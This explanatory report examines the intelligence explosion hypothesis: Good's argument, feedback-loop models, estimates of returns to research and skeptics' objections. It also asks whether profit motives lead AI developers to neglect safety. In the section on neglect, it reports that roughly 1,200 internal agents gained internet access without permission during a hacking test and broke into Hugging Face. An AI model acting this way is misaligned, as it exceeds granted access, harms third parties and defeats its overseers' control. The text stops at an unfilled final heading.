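# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and whether commercial incentives push AI developers to neglect safety

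## What the two claims say

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to do AI research could improve AI so fast that years of progress would happen in months or less. The second claim is that competition for profit makes AI developers put capability ahead of safety. Developers here are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept either one without the other, although the two are often presented together as a single story about a reckless race to build AI that builds better AI.

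### Good's argument

The idea of an explosion is much older than the present industry. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs a better machine in 1959. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, gives both passages. The version that later writers cite is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its central argument takes a few lines, and runs as follows:

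1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, so it can design a machine that is better again.
5. The sequence runs away, and human intelligence falls far behind.

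Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many people omit this condition when they quote him. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is a truism. Step 3 follows if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, because a designer better than any person can improve on the best thing people have designed. The argument depends mostly on step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out formally in *The Singularity* (2010) and considered the assumption behind this step the most crucial. He called it the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

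Whether intelligence explodes depends heavily on whether the gains are "proportionate". If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, after 25 generations the latest machine is almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers gives an example in which returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they add up to only about 21%. Better designers keep producing still better designers in both cases, which is all that Good's wording requires, but intelligence explodes only in the first, where the rate of improvement doesn't fall. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if a more intelligent system is not necessarily a better designer.

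Good's steps also leave out time. If each generation took ten years to build the next, the elevenfold gain would take two and a half centuries. Chalmers fills the gap with an extra premise, that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the "generation time", and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that modelers have neglected it. Skeptics also tend to object to step 4. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the growth to keep accelerating after that, through many further tenfold increases.

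### A process, an outcome and a curve

People use three terms interchangeably, which causes confusion. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord uses the term for every degree of automation, from people doing almost all the work to machines doing all of it, and for every result, including a modest speed-up and gains that soon fizzle out. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some developers apply the term to any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. The computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University points out in the same article that programmers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. On the broad definition, recursive self-improvement therefore began some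 time ago, but we can infer very little from that alone about where it leads.

An intelligence explosion is one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed at double, five years of progress would take two and a half. That would be recursive self-improvement with large consequences, but well short of an explosion.

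In the mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers quotes an illustration that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, machines as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, so an infinite number of doublings would fit within that time. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes this literally, since they generally expect some limit to intervene first. He also shows that growth can be explosive without reaching infinity at a finite date, so a forecaster can expect an explosion without expecting a singularity in this sense. Chalmers uses "singularity" more widely, for Good's mechanism as a whole, and popular writers apply it to almost any bewildering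 technological change.

### Software and hardware

Good did not say what the machines would improve, but today's writers do, because the answer affects how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Chan and colleagues count the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI as software, and the quality and quantity of the chips as hardware. Suppose an AI system finds an algorithm that halves the computation a model needs for a given task. The same chips can then run twice as many copies of the model, and the extra copies can start looking for the next improvement almost at once. If the system designs a better chip instead, someone has to manufacture it, build a data center to hold it and find the electricity. That takes years, and until machines can speed up factories and construction too, this physical work determines the time between generations.

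For this reason, most of the current argument is about a software-driven explosion on a fixed stock of chips. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the loop must be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on) or in the number of human researchers. The paper distinguishes software progress that lets AI do a larger share of research tasks from progress that lets it do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already handles. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do, so the fact that a developer's models get cheaper every month doesn't show that an explosion is near.

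### What it would mean to neglect safety

The commercial claim makes two statements. The first is that developers make too little safety effort, meaning that they devote too little money, staff and compute to making their models less likely to cause serious harm, and accept too little delay for that purpose. The second is that competition for profit is the reason. The first could be true and the second false if developers fell short because they were overconfident or because governments urged them on.

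Safety effort comes in four main kinds, each with a different downside for the developer. Research into making models behave as intended, and detecting when they do not, uses people and compute that could have gone into capability. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before release takes time. Restraint in release, which means delaying a model, limiting who may use it or keeping it back altogether, reduces revenue. Oversight of models used inside the company slows research, because it involves watching the AI systems that write the developer's code and run its experiments, and stopping them when necessary.

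Outsiders find internal oversight the hardest to judge. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use new systems in their own research first, so much of that research could be automated without outsiders knowing. They describe a 2026 case in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents gained internet access without permission during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. A developer can put more effort into some kinds of safety work than others, so its spending on safety research is weak evidence of how carefully it watches its own agents.

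"Neglect" also has at least three meanings, and a good deal of the quarrel over whether developers neglect safety comes from mixing them.

In this report, "neglect of safety" without further qualification means doing less for safety than society would want. Suppose a test costs a developer $50 million and removes $200 million of expected harm. Only $20 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The other $180 million is external harm, which falls on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses skips the test, although society would be $150 million better off with it. For AI, the external harm could be very large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The example doesn't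 depend on competition, so a monopolist would skip the test too.

In one sense, neglect means doing less for safety than the developer promised in its own published policy. This kind of neglect is the easiest to check but the least informative about danger, because a company can keep a promise that was too weak or break one that was stricter than necessary.

In one version of the claim, a developer does less safety work than it would choose if its rivals did the same. Suppose two developers would each gladly spend three more months on testing if the other also waited, but each expects to lose its customers if it waits alone. Both then release early and regret it. This version requires competition, and it is the one that the theory of races describes. It is hard to observe because it depends on what a company would do in circumstances that have not arisen. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a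 prospectus, known as an S-1, to sell shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will not slow development on its own and wants most such measures to apply to the whole industry. A developer caught in a race it dislikes would take that position, but so would one that had no wish to slow down.

### Why being first might pay

Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually detailed view of how an AI developer earns and raises money. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that businesses supply roughly 80% of its revenue, that they pay according to how much they use the models,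 and that this income looks likely to recur but isn't guaranteed by contract. Nearly half of the revenue comes through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for the same users. Sales do not cover the company's planned spending. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised from investors so far, against commitments of roughly $800 billion for compute. Investors supply such sums because they expect far larger profits later. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reports a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion.

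This gives developers a reason to hurry. Customers without long contracts can move to whichever model is best this month, and the leader finds it easier to raise money for the compute to build its next model. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but added that the lead "could be fleeting". A lead may also be worth less than its holders hope. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a chief executive who thinks that business customers may leave the leading developers for cheaper models that do the job as well. If so, a developer in second place with low prices might have a better business than the leader.

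Developers also have a reason to be first if they expect AI to improve itself. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. This motive is stronger the more a developer expects from self-improvement, so it is evidence for the commercial claim only if we already know what developers believe. The prospect of sales and investment gives them a reason to be first whatever they believe about self-improvement. The law also does not require every developer to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. How much weight such a company gives that duty when a rival is about to release a better model can be judged only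 from its conduct.

### Four positions

An intelligence explosion depends on how much more and better researchers speed up AI research, while neglect of safety depends on companies' incentives and how they react to them. A government project with no competitors or customers could set off an explosion, and an industry whose technology hardly changes can neglect safety for decades. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. Even if every developer were racing toward self-improving AI, their hopes for it could be mistaken.

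Someone who accepts both claims will probably sound like Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). The same paper introduces Recursive, a start-up whose declared business is "safe, self-improving superintelligence". A founder who means this accepts that self-improvement will be very rapid but rejects the claim about neglecting safety, at least for their own firm, because they think a commercial company can manage the process responsibly.

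A regulator or consumer advocate might hold the opposite combination of views, expecting no intelligence explosion but regarding AI as an ordinary product that companies rush to market with defects that harm people. An investor who sees software improving steadily, and customers dropping suppliers whose products malfunction, would reject both claims. Thorstad rejects the explosion, but his argument concerns growth rather than commercial incentives, so a reader he convinces could agree with either the consumer advocate or the investor.

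Many people accept the claims only in part. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, treat an explosion as a possibility that deserves urgent preparation. They recommend tools for verifying agreements to slow down, citing "competitive pressures to race ahead". They do not say that an explosion is certain or that developers are already neglecting safety. The two claims also interact, because a developer that expects an explosion has more reason to hurry.

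## The case that automated AI research will cause an intelligence explosion

Good's argument left open whether each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Chalmers and Yudkowsky tried to settle this by reasoning about intelligence in general. More recent writers treat AI research as an industry whose workers could soon be AI systems, and use the industry's history to estimate whether research would then speed up.

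### Returns on intelligence

Chalmers argues that people will build AI about as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and that this AI will lead to systems as far beyond the cleverest person as the cleverest person is beyond a mouse. He supports the second claim by arguing that engineers can usually extend whatever method first succeeded. Having children produces human-level intelligence, and nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses, but a programmer can nearly always improve a program. All three claims are conditional on nothing intervening, such as a war, a ban or a decision not to go ahead.

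The third claim depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers weakens to make it easier to defend. If a hundred generations of one type of system would be enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis has to hold only for that type and those hundred generations.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. Suppose people can write a program that programs better than they do, and every gain in programming ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to write programs that program better. Programming ability will then explode, and any ability closely tied to it will rise too. Other abilities may not change. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is likelier to rise than the capacity to be happy. On this version of the argument, a machine could start the explosion by being good at building its successor, even if it didn't surpass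 people at everything.

None of this shows that the gains would stay proportionate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence and treated the question as one of return on investment, where a machine uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence and the return is how much more it gains. He illustrates the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to less than one. Fermi's team raised the average to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not emerged late, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average.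 The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to.

Yudkowsky expects the return on intelligence to be well above one, mainly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to find. Natural selection is a blind process whose power stayed roughly constant as brains improved. If it could still make steady progress, a designer that grows more capable with every success should make accelerating progress. Farming, science and computers made people richer and more knowledgeable, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could rewrite its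 own algorithms. Yudkowsky sees plenty of room for it to improve, since the human brain is so badly suited to some kinds of thinking that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

He concludes that a self-improving machine working without human help will either get stuck or start growing very rapidly, and that few machines will fall in between. He adds that an intelligent system that meets an obstacle will look for a way around it, unlike uranium, which does not push a control rod back out.

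The evidence from fossils is thin. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the three species "incredibly oversimplified", and he accepts that the difficulty of evolving a brain almost certainly follows a different curve from that of engineering an AI. His other evidence is mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in playing strength, while Intel's chips improved faster than its research spending grew. He thinks no single law covers all these cases, so someone would have to measure the returns in AI research itself.

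### Millions of researchers

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson based the modern argument on labor, which is easier to count than intelligence. They suppose that AI can do every task in AI software research, and ask how much research labor a developer would then have.

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies at once. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated the number at hundreds of thousands, each writing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

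Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from the amount of text that a developer's chips can produce. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as equivalent to one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction, their range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading developers now employ.

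This calculation assumes that a model able to match an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that it might cost much more. If the first such model needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect this problem to pass quickly because models keep getting cheaper to run. According to a study that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. Developers also use much of this compute to serve customers, and neither estimate includes the sales they would lose by using it for research instead.

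Even so, the automated workforce would probably be far larger than any that has ever worked on AI. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, in which case AI progress would surely slow a great deal. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and they guess that it would double every month or two once AI did all the research. That would be three to six times faster, with a workforce perhaps a thousand times larger than the developers' present research staff, so they already allow for an enormous amount of wasted effort.

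Such a jump could happen only once. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, which depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

### A model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a simple example. A developer has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the developer has learned to run the AI on half the compute, so the same chips now run two researchers. If each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down, because the work triples while the workforce only doubles. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. If each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half,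 and each later halving is quicker still.

The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances in a whole economy. Ord sets out how modelers have adapted it to AI:

A′ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software. If this year's models need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. A′ is the speed at which A is rising.
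- L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If λ is 0.5, they get only 1.41 times as much done.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a month falls by half.

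Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, meaning its percentage improvement per unit of time:

A′/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. A rises, the last term shrinks, and developers have to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate. Full automation changes this. The amount of labor is then the compute available for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = C · A. Putting this into the growth rate gives

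A′/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C is constant and the growth rate depends only on A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement in software raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, software grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. Modelers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is what they call the returns to research effort.

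Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about four months. If λ is 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long, so the second takes about seven months.

| Months for each doubling | λ = 1.5 (r = 1.5) | λ = 1 (r = 1) | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
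|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| All four | 15.4 | 24.0 | 33.7 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

Software becomes 16 times better in every column. In the first, this takes about 15 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings would fit into 20.5 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In the last column, progress continues but slows down.

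The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Eth and Davidson also work through a case in which r is 0.7, but they leave out duplication. This sets λ at 1 and β at 1.43, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. They start from a doubling time of one month, assuming the new workforce has already sped up progress. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress becomes slow. The first year of full automation could therefore bring dramatic progress even if the loop failed to sustain itself.

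Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a labor explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows without limit but none of them gets cleverer. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that, oddly, if only the quantity of labor matters, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's most accomplished researchers. Chan and colleagues think the model may understate the case, because if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, making the AI more intelligent adds more to research than the equation allows.

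### Estimates of r

Researchers can try to estimate r before AI research is fully automated, because the same ratio describes research by people. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input. If software quality doubles every six months while research input doubles every year, r is 2.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill worked with Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. They measured research input by counting the papers published each year on computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given standard had fallen.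 They then estimated statistically which values of r fitted both.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. There is a 90% chance that the true value for language models is between 1.07 and 3.21, so even the lower end of that range is above the threshold for acceleration. The equivalent ranges for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Based on these estimates, acceleration is more likely than not. The estimate for language models matters most because automated researchers are most likely to be built on them.

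Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique that language models depend on and that owes much to work in computer vision. The output data consist of one average growth rate for each subfield, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace. Their fitted values of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, and Jones's original model rules it out. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than either of its parts.

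Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute from late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With compute weighted as two thirds of the input and labor as one third, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. All these estimates assume that research input can grow freely, and they all fall below 1 when Ho and Whitfill allow for a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

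These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not count on discoveries of that kind, and r would be lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, including further training and better tools for the model to use. Counting these would raise r. Including academic research might raise it too. Academic research has grown more slowly than research at the big developers, so the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

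Eth and Davidson had earlier used similar figures from Epoch AI, which put r at 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for learning to play games from limited data, 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. They then raised the estimate, perhaps twofold for improvements outside the main training and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gave a best guess of between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. The three adjustments are judgments, and together they affect the answer more than the data do. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software-driven explosion is "at least decently likely". Their range includes 1, so it could not support a much stronger claim.

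### How fast it could go

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to project how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging the central values for the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed for training. After eight to nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, which would be an intelligence explosion. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks.

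The timetable uses the implausible value of λ, but correcting it makes less difference than one might expect. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the timetable becomes about 23 months. The timetable is probably too slow, because it starts at today's pace and so assumes that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. If software were already doubling every month when full automation arrived, as Eth and Davidson think possible, a further tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

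A larger uncertainty is whether r would stay at its current value. It must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to how much any software can get out of a given set of chips. Chan and colleagues' timetable requires software to become several hundred times better before this happens. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the cleverest possible. The first AI systems able to automate research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that there are much more efficient ways to learn.

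Economists have tested the equation only against economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and an explosion would involve growth many times faster. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not finish the research in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

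Davidson tried to allow for such limits in a later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It puts the chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%. Davidson's summary of the paper gives about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from compute and software together. Growth in the stock of chips would add to the progress from software. Davidson, a leading proponent of the hypothesis, therefore thinks the more extreme version unlikely, and his 60% includes outcomes in which AI advances only three or four times as fast as it has recently.

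Chan and colleagues set out the full case in September 2026. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but the feedback was weak because people still did most of the designing. If an AI did all the research on its successor, each improvement would feed fully into the next. They calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or a few years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. They say that diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow training runs might prevent an explosion. They think the estimates of r favor acceleration despite diminishing returns, but they describe the evidence on the other obstacles as mixed, indirect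 or missing. They conclude only that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with what is known so far.

### The authors and their employers

The paper attracted attention largely because of who signed it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI. Others are OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Another author, the economist Anton Korinek, has posts at Anthropic and the University of Virginia.

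These ties could both inform and bias the authors' judgment. People inside the developers can see how much research AI already does, which outsiders mostly cannot. But they also have reasons to overestimate what it will lead to. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, and people who have devoted their careers to a goal tend to believe they can reach it. A company can also attract investors more easily if it might soon set off an intelligence explosion than if it makes useful office software. Authors without such employers may have commitments of their own. Hinton, for example, has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and a forecast of very rapid progress makes those warnings more urgent.

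The paper's recommendations are some evidence against a commercial motive. It recommends that governments require developers to report how far they have automated their research, consider letting independent evaluators examine models before developers use them internally, and prepare ways to pause some of the work. These measures would take time and money from the writers' employers. Anyone can also check the estimates of r, because Ho and Whitfill published their method and used public data on papers.

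The paper's 22 authors should still not count as 22 independent confirmations. Eth and Davidson are two of them, and Ho commented on a draft. The paper does not offer a new measurement of r, so earlier reasons to doubt the estimates still apply. Chan and colleagues say that researchers would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems to improve the estimates. Developers, including those that employ some of the paper's authors, hold much of that information.

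## The case that AI progress will not explode

Most skeptics accept that AI can help build better AI, but doubt that the help would be strong enough, for long enough, to make progress explode. Thorstad makes the most systematic case for this doubt. He argues against an ambitious version of the hypothesis, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person.

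### An unusual kind of growth

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Something that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while something that doubles every two years takes about twenty. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that we should think such growth improbable until someone produces strong evidence for it, and that showing that no law of physics forbids it is not enough.

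In practice, accelerating growth also tends to end. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Today's proponents claim less than Bostrom did. Chan and colleagues' timetable requires software to become several hundred times better. At their starting doubling time of 4.5 months, that would take about three years without any acceleration. The unusual part of their forecast is that the pace rises tenfold. They still have to show that this would happen, but doing so takes less evidence than showing that machines will surpass us as far as we surpass mice.

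### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but later ones take days or weeks. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

Thorstad's example closest to AI comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but the research needed to keep up that rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad sees no reason why AI researchers would escape this problem, because ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

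The usual reply is that the model of the feedback loop already includes this effect, as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion build it in. An explosion requires research effort to rise faster than difficulty does. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, chips went through about 21 doublings in 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives a rough estimate for r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. So even in the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, fully automated research would have accelerated if nothing else had held it back. People still did most of the work of chip design, which is why it did not explode.

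So rising difficulty alone cannot settle whether AI progress will explode. But r may not be as high for AI software, where the estimates are close enough to 1 for modest errors to matter.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole process can go. Thorstad points out that if one tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest can be sped up without limit. He doubts that algorithms which mathematicians have studied for decades can be improved much further. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants. Physics also limits hardware. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chips overheat.

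Limits of this kind do not always prevent an explosion. A process that became ten times faster would fit ten years of progress into one, which meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion. If half the work could not be sped up, the whole process would become at most twice as fast, which would not meet it. Much therefore depends on the size of the slowest step. In AI research, that step is probably running experiments, which need scarce compute. Mines and factories matter less to a software-driven explosion. Physical limits will eventually stop growth, though not necessarily soon.

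### Does more computing power mean more intelligence?

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve, such as computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, compute grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

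But whether a gain counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale. On chess's Elo rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Nobody has shown which kind of scale suits intelligence.

The argument from labor avoids the problem because it relies on the number of researchers, not on a measure of their intelligence. Thorstad's objection is stronger against Good's original argument, which requires each machine to be more intelligent than the last.

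It also weakens the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the birth of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both criticisms are sound. Estimates of r are better supported because they draw on years of data about a whole field, but they too cover only a limited period.

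In Bostrom's model, the rate at which AI improves is the design effort that goes into it divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If smarter AI supplies proportionally more effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall for growth to be faster than exponential. He supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he considers broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

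With the first correction, Bostrom's formula still produces growth faster than exponential. Chips improved about three-million-fold while the research effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort needed for each added unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on the second correction, which depends on the unsettled question of scale.

Thorstad's reply to Bostrom's other evidence is stronger. Bostrom cites quick improvements to the first digital copy of a human brain, training on the entire Library of Congress, and better hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would last. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and Thorstad answers that this restates the hope without supporting it.

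### Naam's estimate of the loop

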